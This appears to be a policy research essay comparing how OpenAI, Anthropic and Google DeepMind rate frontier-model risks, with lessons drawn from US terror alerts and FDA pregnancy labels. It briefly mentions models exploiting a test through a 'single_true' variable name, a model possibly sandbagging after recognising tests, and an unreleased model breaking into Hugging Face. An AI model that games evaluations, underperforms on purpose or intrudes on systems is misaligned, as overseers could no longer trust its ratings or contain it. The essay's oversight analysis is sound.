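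Researchers at GovAI have said little against the separation. Williams and Freund mention Anthropic's compliance framework only in a footnote and don't criticize it. They observe that the information in Anthropic's voluntary Risk Reports broadly matches what California and the EU expect in developers' reports, which suggests that one set of documents could cover much of both voluntary and legal reporting. The GovAI author who reviewed Google's latest framework tentatively welcomed its use of a single document.

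METR's example is better evidence that two documents are unnecessary. It combines the European and Californian requirements in one text, with a key showing which passages come from each law and which come from neither. A company could mark its voluntary promises the same way. METR warns that the example may not fully comply with either law. The worry about liability also remains, because a court might not respect the markings.

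On balance, a second document is defensible, but OpenAI had no good reason to use different names for the levels in it. Readers have to compare two tables to learn that Tier 2 means High. OpenAI could have used its existing names in both documents, or at least stated which tier matches which level and which promises appear in only one document.

### Who gets to see a Tier 1 rating

OpenAI says it publishes details of its assessments under the Frontier Governance Framework in system cards or other reports when it launches a model. Its system card for GPT-6.2 uses the levels High and Critical, and it isn't clear whether OpenAI has published a Tier 1 rating for any model.

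Readers can work out some of the tiers themselves. All three models in the September generation were at least High in cybersecurity, so they belong in Tier 2 or 3, and Tier 1 would be empty. Readers can't do the same for loss of control. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra below High in self-improvement, but its loss-of-control tier also depends on how well it can deceive the people overseeing it.

A low tier would be more useful to a regulator, who has to deal with many more models than one company's latest releases. The EU presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses systemic risk. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting say they assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have to comply, and warn that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years. Most of those models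 would be well behind the leading ones. If their developers all used OpenAI's tiers, a large share of the models might be in Tier 1, and the AI Office would need another way to tell them apart.

It will have one, because signatories must send it much more than a tier. For each model, they report all relevant test results, with at least five random input and output samples from each test. They also estimate the probability and severity of harm, and compare the risk when safeguards are in place with the risk when testers have brought out the model's full abilities.

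Developers have to publish little of this. Under the Code, a developer can skip even a public summary of its report if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. To qualify, the new model must, among other things, score no higher than the earlier one on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless differences. Weaker models are the most likely to qualify, so the Code requires developers to publish least about the models that belong in Tier 1. California's law still requires a public report on a new frontier model, but an ordinary system card is enough.

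## What happened when other fields cut back or replaced their risk levels?

Terrorism warnings in the United States once had the same defect as OpenAI's Tier 1, because a single label covered almost every case. On 12 March 2002, six months after the 11 September attacks, the government introduced a five-colour scale for the risk of an attack: green (low), blue (guarded), yellow (elevated), orange (high) and red (severe). The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) later took over the scale, and replaced it in 2011.

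In *The Problem of Warning*, a Stanford honours thesis, Grossman (2015) quotes a former official on why the government wanted colour-coded threat levels. Officials had kept announcing that the threat had gone up, without giving details. The former official said "there was no baseline", so people could not tell whether one week was worse than the last.

### Five colours, two in general use

The alert level started at yellow. The Heritage Foundation's *National Terrorism Threat Level* counts 17 changes, none to the lower levels, green and blue, and only one to red. The red alert lasted three days in August 2006 and applied only to flights from Britain. Officials put the whole country at orange five times, for 93 days in all, and the last period ended in January 2004. For the next seven years the national level stayed at yellow, and officials raised it only for particular industries or cities.

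By the measure used earlier for AI ratings, the national colour on a random day carried about 0.18 bits of information, out of a possible 2.32 for five colours. Deleting green, blue and red, which had never applied nationally, would not have changed that figure. But the unused lower colours may have done some harm by making yellow, the normal level, look like a warning.

In a 2004 survey by Congress's audit office, summarized by the Transparency Policy Project, federal agencies reported that the step from yellow to orange on the Homeland Security threat scale barely affected what they did, because they kept security high all the time. The Congressional Research Service's *Homeland Security Advisory System* (2008) lists vague warnings and a lack of specific protective measures among the scale's problems.

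### What the 2009 task force found

In 2009 a task force of former officials, police chiefs, mayors and academics reviewed the scale. According to its main findings, reproduced by Security Debrief, the public was at best indifferent to the colours and at worst had lost confidence in them. The task force also found that the scale had worked better for police forces, state governments and companies, because they had drawn up plans for each level and could use alerts aimed at one place or industry. This is more favourable than the 2004 survey's findings, perhaps because most of the targeted alerts came later.

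The task force also found that the level went up more easily than it came down, and wrote that "the escalators need to run both ways". The clearest example is aviation, where officials put all flights at orange in August 2006 and never lowered them again. According to the Homeland Security Advisory Council's *Summary of Teleconference Held on September 15, 2009* (2009), one adviser at the meeting that approved the findings said that New York and Washington seemed to have been at orange permanently since the attacks, and that this undermined the level's importance. The chair replied that most of the country was at yellow.

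The task force recommended cutting the five levels to three, with "guarded" as the normal one. It split evenly on whether to keep colours. Its most direct remedy for inflation was that any higher level would lapse after 15 days unless credible intelligence justified keeping it, so officials who wanted to stay at orange would have had to make the case for it.

An AI developer can't copy that rule as it stands, because a plot may collapse within 15 days but a model doesn't become less capable. The developer could set a date by which it must confirm or withdraw each precautionary rating, and keep the safeguards in place until then. That would at least stop a rating from staying precautionary only because nobody had reviewed it.

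### Two levels, then one below them

DHS cut further than the task force had proposed. It replaced the colours on 20 April 2011 with the National Terrorism Advisory System, which had two kinds of alert, according to CNN's *Terror Alert Systems Fast Facts*. An elevated alert warned of a credible threat, and an imminent alert warned of one that was also specific and impending.

By December 2015 DHS had issued no alerts of either kind, as PJ Media's *Your Updated Terror Alert System* (2015) reports. Grossman, writing that May, calls the new system "equally broken". The lack of alerts doesn't prove that, since there may have been no threat in those four years that warranted one. But DHS had come to think the alerts were too hard to trigger. Officials had considered issuing one in 2015 and decided that they lacked specific enough information, according to CBS News' *US Adds 'Bulletin' Category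 To Terror Alert System* (2015). Jeh Johnson, the secretary of homeland security, told reporters that the system didn't work because it depended on "a specific, credible, terrorist threat", Gephardt Daily reported. He was worried about people whom terrorist groups inspire from a distance, such as the attackers who had just killed 14 people in California. That danger can grow without officials knowing of any particular plot.

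The Department of Homeland Security therefore added a lower category, the Bulletin. According to a department fact sheet, Bulletins describe general trends, including in situations that don't justify an alert. Google gave a similar reason for its TCLs, which were meant to catch less extreme risks sooner.

DHS soon used the new category regularly. The first Bulletin ran for six months, and DHS issued the next one the day before it expired, according to Intelligence Community News' *Statement by DHS Secretary Johnson on the new NTAS Bulletin* (2016). Security Magazine's *DHS issues national terrorism alert due to recent acts of targeted violence* reports that a later Bulletin was the seventh since January 2021 and replaced one still in force. By June 2025, DHS had issued at least a dozen Bulletins but apparently no alerts.

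When one Bulletin follows another without a gap, people learn no more from the fact that one is in force than they did from yellow, though they can still learn from its text. In June 2025 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) warned of a heightened threat from the conflict with Iran, in a Bulletin due to expire after three months. The department's *DHS Issues National Terrorism Advisory System Bulletin Amid Israel-Iran Conflict* (2025) adds that there were no specific credible threats, so neither alert would have fitted. After new strikes on Iran in February 2026, DHS at first issued nothing, and Homeland Security Today's *Iran Strike Operation Epic Fury Underway* (2026), an opinion piece, called the silence hard to justify. The absence of a Bulletin could be news only because Bulletins were no longer continuous.

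DHS and OpenAI each cut a scale to two levels and had opposite problems. DHS set its lower threshold so high that nothing reached it, while most of OpenAI's latest models are at or above High in cybersecurity. In both cases, where the thresholds were set mattered more than the number of levels.

### A letter for every drug

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator, had a different problem. Its labels varied a good deal but still misled people. From 1979, it required nearly every prescription drug that enters the bloodstream to carry a letter for its risk in pregnancy. The table condenses the definitions in the FDA's *Content and Format of Labeling for Human Prescription Drug and Biological Products* (2008), which proposed abolishing the letters.

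| Letter | Evidence | Judgment about benefit |
|---|---|---|
| A | Good studies in pregnant women found no risk | None |
| B | Animal studies found no harm and there are no good human studies, OR animal studies found harm but good human studies did not | None |
| C | Animal studies found harm and there are no good human studies, OR there are no studies of either kind | In the first case, benefits may justify the risk |
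| D | There is evidence of harm in humans | Benefits may justify the risk |
| X | There is evidence of harm in animals or humans | The risk clearly outweighs any benefit |

More than 60% of the drugs with a letter were in category C. Each letter could still have carried up to 1.77 bits of information, about ten times as much as the national terror colour, but much of it wasn't about danger. Category C contained both drugs that had harmed animals and drugs that nobody had tested. A High rating given as a precaution creates the same confusion if the developer doesn't label it that way.

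Doctors read the letters as grades that ran from safe to dangerous. But a drug could be in D because researchers had found a small risk in humans, while an untested drug in C might be far more dangerous. Two drugs with similar risks could also get different letters if one of them treated a more serious disease. *Evaluation of Drug Labels Following the 2015 Pregnancy and Lactation Labeling Rule*, a peer-reviewed study, also explains that the letters described the type and amount of data, but clinicians took them for a ranking of risk.

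The drug labels already had descriptive text beside the letter. But when researchers working for the FDA interviewed 54 health care providers in 2009, many relied almost entirely on the letter, and often they had looked it up somewhere other than the drug's own label. This weakens the case for keeping both letters and text, which many people asked for when the FDA invited comments. Eleven comments supported abolishing the letters, and 16 wanted to keep them or replace them with another standard scheme, according to the FDA's final rule, *Content and Format of Labeling for Human Prescription Drug and Biological Products* (2014).

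### Paragraphs in place of letters

The FDA first looked for better categories. It tested many models on drugs whose risks were already known, but none separated the drugs reliably. In 2008 it proposed standard sentences instead, some of which would have called the likelihood of increased risk low, moderate or high. These sentences were another set of levels, and the FDA dropped them because, according to its *Questions and Answers on the Pregnancy and Lactation Labeling Rule* (2014), they "had the same limitations as the letter categories". Written descriptions can easily reintroduce levels, as happened in Anthropic's Risk Reports.

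The FDA's final rule took effect on 30 June 2015. It requires a drug's label to summarize the risks, give advice relevant to treatment, and describe the data behind both. For drugs that enter the bloodstream, the summary must state how often birth defects and miscarriages occur in the general population, which gives readers the kind of baseline that terrorism warnings lacked before 2002. If human studies show an increased risk, the summary must compare it with the rate among women who have the same disease but did not take the drug or, if that rate is unknown, with the rate in the general population. If there are no human data, the summary must say so.

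Manufacturers of drugs approved before 30 June 2001 had to delete the letter but did not have to write the new text, although the FDA encouraged them to.

### What prescribers made of the change

In 1999, before the change, the FDA showed focus groups of obstetricians and family doctors sample labels for three invented drugs, and the doctors preferred the new format to the old. A year later, obstetricians and nurse-midwives complained that phrases such as "may increase" were too vague. They also thought that some sentences meant to express different degrees of risk overlapped.

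The letters have stayed in use since then because people are familiar with them. In *Medications and pregnancy*, an interview study of community pharmacists in Australia, most participants wanted to keep letter categories or combine them with text because they were used to the letters. *Do Drugs Used in Obstetric Anesthesia Interfere with Early Breastfeeding?*, a review, predicts that the American letters will take some time to disappear for the same reason. *Patterns and determinants of prescribed drug use among pregnant women*, a study of an Ethiopian hospital, still sorted prescriptions by the FDA's letters four years after the rule took effect, though it recommended the new labels.

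These studies measured doctors' preferences and habits, and doctors can prefer a label that misleads them. None tested whether doctors understand the paragraphs better or prescribe better because of them. The FDA estimated that the change would cost $67 million to $78 million over ten years, but it could not quantify the benefits because it had no information on how better labels would affect prescribing or patients.

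The nearest thing to evidence on understanding comes from Embryotox, a German website that gives each drug a colour and a fact sheet. In *Use of the Online Portal “Embryotox” in Routine Health Care*, 67% of 14,562 users reported that a fact sheet had changed their view of a drug's risk. Half of all users thought the risk was lower after reading it, and 16% thought it was higher. Text beside a simple label can therefore change people's minds, at least if they sought it out. But the users were reporting their own reactions, and because they all also saw the colour, the result doesn't show what the text would have done alone.

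Written descriptions also can't make up for missing data. In *Experiences and Perspectives of Marketing Authorisation Holders towards Medication Safety Monitoring*, drug company staff said that the pregnancy section in European labels often contains only a vague statement, such as that nobody has studied the drug in pregnancy. Doctors can't do much with such a statement, but it is more honest than a C rating, which could mean either evidence of harm or a lack of data.

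### Self-rating and rising capabilities

Prose is riskier for AI developers to adopt than it was for the FDA, because developers rate their own products. Drug manufacturers help write the prose that replaced the FDA's letters, but FDA reviewers share in deciding the content, and a manufacturer breaks the law if it lets a label become misleading. When Anthropic replaces a level with a Risk Report, it chooses the evidence itself, and the outside reviewers it invites cannot make it change the text. The FDA's experience therefore supports replacing levels with prose only where someone independent can correct the prose.

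DHS had no product to sell, and its officials had more reason to fear blame for a missed attack than the consequences of an unnecessary alert, so they had an incentive to raise ratings. Anthropic had a reason to keep ratings down because its higher levels were costly to meet.

The things these agencies rated also change differently from AI models. A drug's effect on a fetus stays the same and only knowledge of it improves, so the FDA can write a paragraph and amend it as studies come in. Terrorist threats rise and fall, so returning to "guarded" by default made sense. AI models mostly get more capable, and neither agency ever had to add higher levels to its scale after everything it rated had reached the top.

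## Do models' ratings differ more after the revisions than before?

OpenAI's cybersecurity ratings vary more than they did before it revised its levels in April 2025. Its self-improvement ratings vary less, and its biology ratings have stopped varying. The cybersecurity ratings vary more because models got much better at hacking, not because of the revision, which gave the same label to every model OpenAI had rated up to then.

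### OpenAI's ratings, release by release

The table covers 19 OpenAI models. "Below" means below High. "Precaution" marks ratings that OpenAI assigned without settled evidence. "Treated" means OpenAI wrote only that it treats the model as having the capability, and "met" means it found that the model meets the threshold.

| Date | Model | Framework | Biology and chemistry | Cybersecurity | Autonomy, later self-improvement |
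|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aug 2024 | GPT-4o | Beta | Low | Low | Low |
| Sept 2024 | o1-preview | Beta | Medium | Low | Low |
| Dec 2024 | o1 | Beta | Medium | Low | Low |
| Jan 2025 | o3-mini | Beta | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Feb 2025 | Deep research | Beta | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Feb 2025 | GPT-4.5 | Beta | Medium | Low | Low |
| Apr 2025 | o3, o4-mini | Version 2 | Below | Below | Below |
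| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Version 2 | High (precaution) | Below | Below |
| Aug 2025 | GPT-5 | Version 2 | High (precaution) | Below | Below |
| Feb 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Version 2 | High (treated) | High (precaution) | Below |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, Luna | Version 2 | High (treated) | High (treated) | Below |
| Sept 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Version 2 | High (precaution) | Critical (met) | Below |
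| Sept 2026 | GPT-6 Sol, Luna | Version 2 | High (treated) | High (treated) | Below |
| Nov 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Version 2 | High (met) | Critical (met) | High (met) |
| Nov 2026 | GPT-6.2 Sol | Version 2 | High (met) | Critical (met) | Below |

The first six rows come from the scorecards that OpenAI published with its models under the beta. All six models were also rated Medium in persuasion, so that category did not distinguish them. OpenAI's first High rating in biology is in its *ChatGPT agent System Card*, for a product that browses the web and runs code on its own. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives identical ratings to a flagship, a cheaper model and a still cheaper one.

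The table leaves out minor updates and several models released between GPT-5 and GPT-5.6, including GPT-5.4, which also had safeguards for High cyber capability. The counts also exclude GPT-6.1 Terra, the subject of OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

### Before and after April 2025

The next table shows the number of times each label was given, the share of models in the most common level, and the entropy in bits. The last column covers only the eight models released since July 2026.

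| Area | Beta, 6 models | Version 2, 13 models | Version 2, latest 8 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Low 1, Medium 5 (83%): 0.65 | Below 2, High 11 (85%): 0.62 | High 8 (100%): 0 |
| Cybersecurity | Low 5, Medium 1 (83%): 0.65 | Below 4, High 6, Critical 3 (46%): 1.53 | High 5, Critical 3 (63%): 0.95 |
| Autonomy, later self-improvement | Low 4, Medium 2 (67%): 0.92 | Below 12, High 1 (92%): 0.39 | Below 7, High 1 (88%): 0.54 |

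The middle column makes the biology ratings look more informative than they are. All of their 0.62 bits come from o3 and o4-mini, which OpenAI released the day after it published version 2. Every model in the table released since July 2025 is rated High, so anyone who knew a model's release date could have predicted its rating without reading the system card. The change in July 2025 was not much of a surprise either. OpenAI says it had announced a month earlier that its models were approaching the threshold and described the safeguards it was preparing.

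Cybersecurity ratings followed the same pattern for longer than one would infer from the 1.53 bits. The models in the table are rated below High up to GPT-5 and High from GPT-5.3-Codex onward. Under version 2, models of the same generation first received different cyber ratings in September 2026. By November, the flagship and the everyday model had the same cyber rating again.

The beta could distinguish between models released at about the same time. Its last two major scorecards came out two days apart, in February 2025. Deep research, a tool that compiles long reports from the web, was rated Medium in all four areas, while GPT-4.5 was rated Medium in biology and persuasion and Low in the other two. These ratings showed that OpenAI was more concerned about a model that could browse and use tools for half an hour than about a larger model that mostly answered questions. Under version 2,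 both would have been classed only as below High.

All these figures depend on what counts as a release, so differences of a few hundredths of a bit are not meaningful. In August 2026, OpenAI issued new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna with unchanged ratings. Counting them separately lowers the cyber figure for the latest models from 0.95 bits to 0.88. Adding GPT-6.1 Terra would change it to 0.92 if the model was rated High, or to 0.99 if it was rated Critical.

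### The same models under both sets of levels

Isolating the effect of the revision requires comparing the same models under both versions. This is easy for the six models rated under the beta version, because they were all rated Low or Medium and version 2 has neither level.

The six models would almost certainly have been below the revised High threshold. OpenAI moved that threshold, and in cybersecurity it probably became easier to reach, so a Medium model could in principle have become High without changing. But o3 was more capable than any of the six (deep research ran on an early version of o3), and OpenAI rated it below High in every area the day after the revision.

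| Area | Six beta models, old levels | Same six, new levels | Thirteen later models, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | 0.65 bits | 0 | 0.62 |
| Cybersecurity | 0.65 bits | 0 | 1.53 |
| Autonomy, later self-improvement | 0.92 bits | 0 | 0.39 |

The change from the second column to the third is the effect of the revision, and the change from the third to the fourth is the effect of newer models. After the revision, readers could no longer tell those six models apart by their labels in any of the three areas, though newer models later brought back some variation. Cybersecurity ratings ended up differing more because models crossed two thresholds in seven months.

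Ratings differed less after the revision, but the drop was fairly small. Before the revision, one model out of six was rated differently from the rest in biology, and the same was true in cybersecurity. If OpenAI had rated GPT-4o Medium in biology, the biology ratings would not have differed before the revision either.

The later models are harder to rate on the 2023 beta's levels. In biology, all eight recent models would still have been at least High, since the beta also gave that rating to models that let a novice make a known weapon. Some might have been Critical, the beta's level for models that could help complete beginners, but OpenAI's tests compare models with experts and don't measure how much they help beginners. None of the eight would have been Low or Medium, so restoring those two levels would not change OpenAI's current biology ratings.

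In cybersecurity, the answer depends on how two models from the September generation, Astra and GPT-6 Luna, would have been rated under the beta. Astra could have reached Critical only through the clause on novel attack strategies, but most of the evidence OpenAI published is about finding and exploiting flaws. GPT-6 Luna might not have reached High, since it failed to exploit any of the browser flaws made public that summer, but it could still have qualified by carrying out a whole attack from someone else's detailed plan.

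If GPT-6 Sol was High in any case, the old cyber levels could have distinguished the three models less well than the new ones, equally well, or better. If Astra and Luna were both High too, the beta's labels would have carried no information about the models. If Astra was Critical or Luna was Medium, but not both, the labels would have carried 0.92 bits, the same as the new ones. If both were true, each model would have had its own label, and the labels would have carried 1.58 bits.

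OpenAI's self-improvement ratings can't be compared with its earlier autonomy ratings. The autonomy levels in the beta version of its framework covered survival and replication as well as research, but the tests it now uses to rate self-improvement cover only research tasks, such as fixing failed experiments and speeding up training.

### Claude models

Anthropic's ratings began to differ a week after it revised its framework. When version 2.2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy took effect in May 2025, every Claude model was still rated ASL-2.

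| Date | Model | Policy version | Designation |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | 2.2 | ASL-3 (precaution) |
| May 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.2 | ASL-2 |
| Aug 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | 2.2 | ASL-3 |
| Sept 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.2 | ASL-3 |
| Oct 2025 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.2 | ASL-2 |
| Nov 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2 | ASL-3 |
| Feb 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.2 | ASL-3; below AI R&D-4 |
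| Sept 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.x | Treated as reaching the lower weapons threshold |
| Nov 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.x | Below the higher weapons threshold |

Anthropic released five of the first seven models at ASL-3 and two at ASL-2, so 71% were at the most common level and the entropy was 0.86 bits. These labels are also more useful than OpenAI's biology ratings over the same period, because they can't be predicted from the release date alone. Anthropic released Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 on the same day with different labels, and released Haiku 4.5 at ASL-2 about two weeks after releasing Sonnet 4.5 at ASL-3.

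The labels began to distinguish between Claude models because some had come close enough to an existing threshold, CBRN-3, that Anthropic could no longer rule out that they had reached it, while others had not. Anthropic had carried CBRN-3 over from its October 2024 policy under a new name, so the older policy would have divided the seven models in the same way. Anthropic's subdivision of its thresholds in March 2025 did not contribute, since the new upper threshold, CBRN-4, separated none of them.

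Readers may have lost more information with version 3.0. In its system card for Opus 5.5, Anthropic treats the model as reaching the threshold for known chemical and biological weapons. In November, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold for new weapons. Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in his review of that model, though he doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability beforehand. Mythos 5.2 has presumably crossed the lower threshold too, which would put both models in the same band.

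The deleted AI R&D-4 threshold, for automating entry-level research, might have separated Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 from their predecessors. Since Opus 4.5, Anthropic had found it increasingly hard to rule out that its models had reached this threshold. If it could not have ruled this out for either Opus 5.5 or Mythos 5.2 under the old policy, seven models would have been rated below the threshold and two at it, an entropy of 0.76 bits. Under the current policy, Anthropic judges both models only against the much higher threshold for dramatic acceleration. If both fall short of it, the entropy is zero. METR's agreement that the risk was low in July suggests that models of that time did fall short. This comparison rests on a guess about what Anthropic would have decided, but the guess is consistent with Anthropic's own warnings.

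### A Gemini rating that fell

Google DeepMind publishes its test results in safety reports and summarizes them in model cards. No Gemini model up to Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, reached a Critical Capability Level (CCL). When models are rated by CCL, the most common category therefore held 100% of them under every version of the framework in that period, and the entropy was zero.

Google's models differed only in whether they had crossed an alert threshold, the warning stage below a CCL. Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed the cybersecurity threshold in 2025. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think crossed the CBRN threshold in August 2025 under version 2.0 of the framework, but Gemini 3 Pro, assessed three months later under version 3.0, did not.

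With "alert" and "no alert" as the labels, that pair of CBRN results carries 1 bit, the most that two labels can carry. But Google attributed the lower result to its new calibration, and there is little reason to think that Gemini 3 Pro knew less biology. Both models would probably have crossed the threshold under version 2.0, and probably neither would have under version 3.0. Either version would then have given them the same label, so the 1 bit reflects the change in the framework. Someone who took it as information about the models would have concluded that the newer one was less dangerous.

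The Tracked Capability Levels, which Google added in April 2026, could divide the large group of models below the CCLs. For stealth, Google mostly renamed an old level, so rating models again would change their labels without distinguishing between them. For CBRN, the lower level is new, and Deep Think would be an obvious model to assess against it. Google has assessed Gemini 4 Argon against both CBRN levels, but measuring how much ratings differ requires more than one model.

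### What a shared rating hides

Identical labels are a problem only if the models differ. The three models in the September generation are good ones to compare because OpenAI ran many of the same tests on all of them. The scores below are percentages, and those in parentheses count Astra's refusals as correct answers.

| Test | Threshold for High | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
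| Virology experiments that went wrong | 31 | 55.8 (63.1) | 50.6 | 49.1 |
| Errors in published lab protocols | 54 | 41.4 (45.4) | 44.4 | 34.9 |
| Tacit laboratory knowledge | 80 | 63.3 (90.0) | 79.2 | 69.2 |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4 | 48.4 (63.5) | 45.3 | 38.6 |
| Exploiting known browser flaws | None given | 100 | 81.7 | 43.4 |
| Exploiting browser flaws from summer 2026 | None given | 31.5 | 5.5 | 0 |
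| Finding flaws in browser code | None given | 85.4 | 66.3 | 34.2 |

In biology, the shared High rating looks about right. Sol and Luna each pass two of the four thresholds. Astra passes two on its raw scores and three when refusals are counted as correct. On tacit knowledge, Astra scores highest of the three models with that adjustment and lowest without it. OpenAI attributes most of the jump in Astra's adjusted scores to safety training.

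The tests for Critical biology are no better for ranking the models. Astra leads on predicting how mutations change a protein's function, with 0.40 against 0.273 for GPT-6 Sol and 0.30 for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. On predicting which virus shells will package correctly, the three scores lie between 0.528 and 0.534. GPT-6 Sol is slightly ahead on predicting which bat coronaviruses can enter which animals' cells, and GPT-5.6 Sol comes closest to the threshold on predicting how viruses that infect bacteria will evolve. No model reaches any of the four thresholds. These results would give an assessor little basis for splitting the models into upper and lower High.

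SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, found much the same in its outside tests. Astra got its highest score yet on virology troubleshooting but scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol on another test of biological knowledge, 61.6% to 67.6%. Astra was clearly better at working alone. When rebuilding biological AI models from their papers, it reached 83% of the published performance, compared with 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes the next model's changes as mixed, without a distinct step up.

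The most serious difference SecureBio found was in the safeguards. With the separate biology classifiers switched off, an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused requests for help getting dangerous DNA orders past screening, although the earlier Astra model had refused them. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. Versions with full production safeguards had refused throughout. Because a High rating describes capability without safeguards, the rating was the same before and after the update.

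In cybersecurity, however, Sol and Luna are both rated High even though Sol scores nearly twice as high as Luna on two of the tests in the table and Luna fails the third completely. An extra level separating them would have given each of the three September models its own label and raised the information in the labels from 0.92 bits to 1.58. Sol's and Luna's scores are far enough apart that assessors could probably have placed them correctly.

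Luna could still cause harm, and this is not a reason to weaken its safeguards. On OpenAI's test modelled on its own internal systems, Sol and Luna each broke one of 22 targets. OpenAI gave both models the same safeguards, so labelling them differently would have helped readers without changing either launch.

OpenAI published the same label for Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol, but it compared them more finely when that saved work. Luna had scored below Sol on every test for High, and OpenAI was confident enough in that comparison to skip the Critical biology tests for Luna. The Swiss avalanche forecasters made the same kind of relative judgment within a danger level.

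### Treated as High, or found to be High

Separating confirmed ratings from precautionary ones might recover some of the lost detail. OpenAI's eight latest models have 17 ratings of High or Critical between them. In 11 cases, OpenAI called the rating precautionary or said only that it was treating the model as having the capability. In the other six, it found that the model met the threshold.

| Area and level | Precaution or "treated" | "Met" |
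|---|---|---|
| Biology, High | 6 | 2 |
| Cybersecurity, High | 5 | 0 |
| Cybersecurity, Critical | 0 | 3 |
| Self-improvement, High | 0 | 1 |

In cybersecurity, separating confirmed from precautionary ratings adds no information, because every High rating is of one kind and every Critical rating is of the other. In biology, it would raise the entropy of the ratings from zero to 0.81 bits. The two confirmed biology ratings are those of the GPT-6.2 models, which "meet" the High threshold according to the system card passage quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Two months earlier, OpenAI had called Astra's rating precautionary.

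It seems unlikely that new evidence settled the question, so the change in wording probably doesn't matter much. Mowshowitz reports that scores on the High biology tests went down slightly between the two releases, and SecureBio saw no clear improvement. The earlier card is also inconsistent, since its summary describes Astra as reaching High in biology while its detailed section describes the rating as precautionary. OpenAI probably used "meet" loosely. If so, the 0.81 bits come from how OpenAI worded the two documents.

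Precautionary ratings also last a long time in biology. OpenAI first assigned one to ChatGPT agent in July 2025 and was still calling Astra's rating precautionary 14 months later. By contrast, it took 25 days to confirm Astra's possible Critical rating in cybersecurity. A precautionary High therefore mainly means that OpenAI has not resolved a doubt. That doubt could be slight for Luna and grave for Astra, but "treated as High" describes both cases.

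### Changing tests and missing models

Comparisons over longer periods are difficult because the tests keep changing. For the Astra release, OpenAI retired both tests it had used to assess High cyber capability, because models had saturated them. It had already replaced two self-improvement tests, one that was becoming saturated and one that contained unsolvable problems.

Some of the old tests were poor measures for other reasons. In one Critical biology test, a model had to find which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target, without knowing that exactly one would. OpenAI found that some intermediate versions of its models had worked out that there was only one from a variable name that included "single_true". Astra scored zero on this test and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6%, which is odd because the stronger model should do better. The replacement tests may well be sounder, but OpenAI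 calls their thresholds preliminary and set them partly by surveying 14 outside experts.

A test can change while keeping the same name. OpenAI slightly altered ExploitBench's scoring between GPT-5.6 and Astra, which raised the scores. It also updated its test of whether models attack surrounding systems during hacking tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol's rate went from 56% to 59.6%. These changes are small, and OpenAI rightly reran the older model each time, but only for one or two generations back. Nobody has published what o1 or GPT-4.5 would score on the 2026 tests, so the re-rating of the early models depends on inference from o3.

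The record also covers only models that the developers released. OpenAI described GPT-6.2 Astra as the first model it was deploying *externally* at High in self-improvement, so an internal model may have reached that level earlier. The unreleased model that broke into Hugging Face isn't in the table. If developers hold back their most dangerous models, the published ratings will differ less than ratings of all their models would.

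There are very few models, and they are not all independent. GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna came from one company in one month, and they share safeguards and probably much of their training, so three identical ratings for them are closer to one observation than to three. The entropies above can't establish that a difference of 0.1 bits is real, and I would not put much weight on a difference of 0.3 bits either.

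Every rating in these tables is the developer's own. Outside testers contributed scores, but the company decided what the scores meant. Mowshowitz credits OpenAI for admitting that GPT-6.2 Astra was High in self-improvement "rather than dodging", which implies that OpenAI could have avoided that rating. He doubts that the GPT-6.2 models deserve a Critical rating in biology, but he isn't confident, because the new Astra shows more signs of recognizing tests than the last one did and might be deliberately underperforming. A model that successfully hid Critical capabilities this way would be rated High, like all the others.
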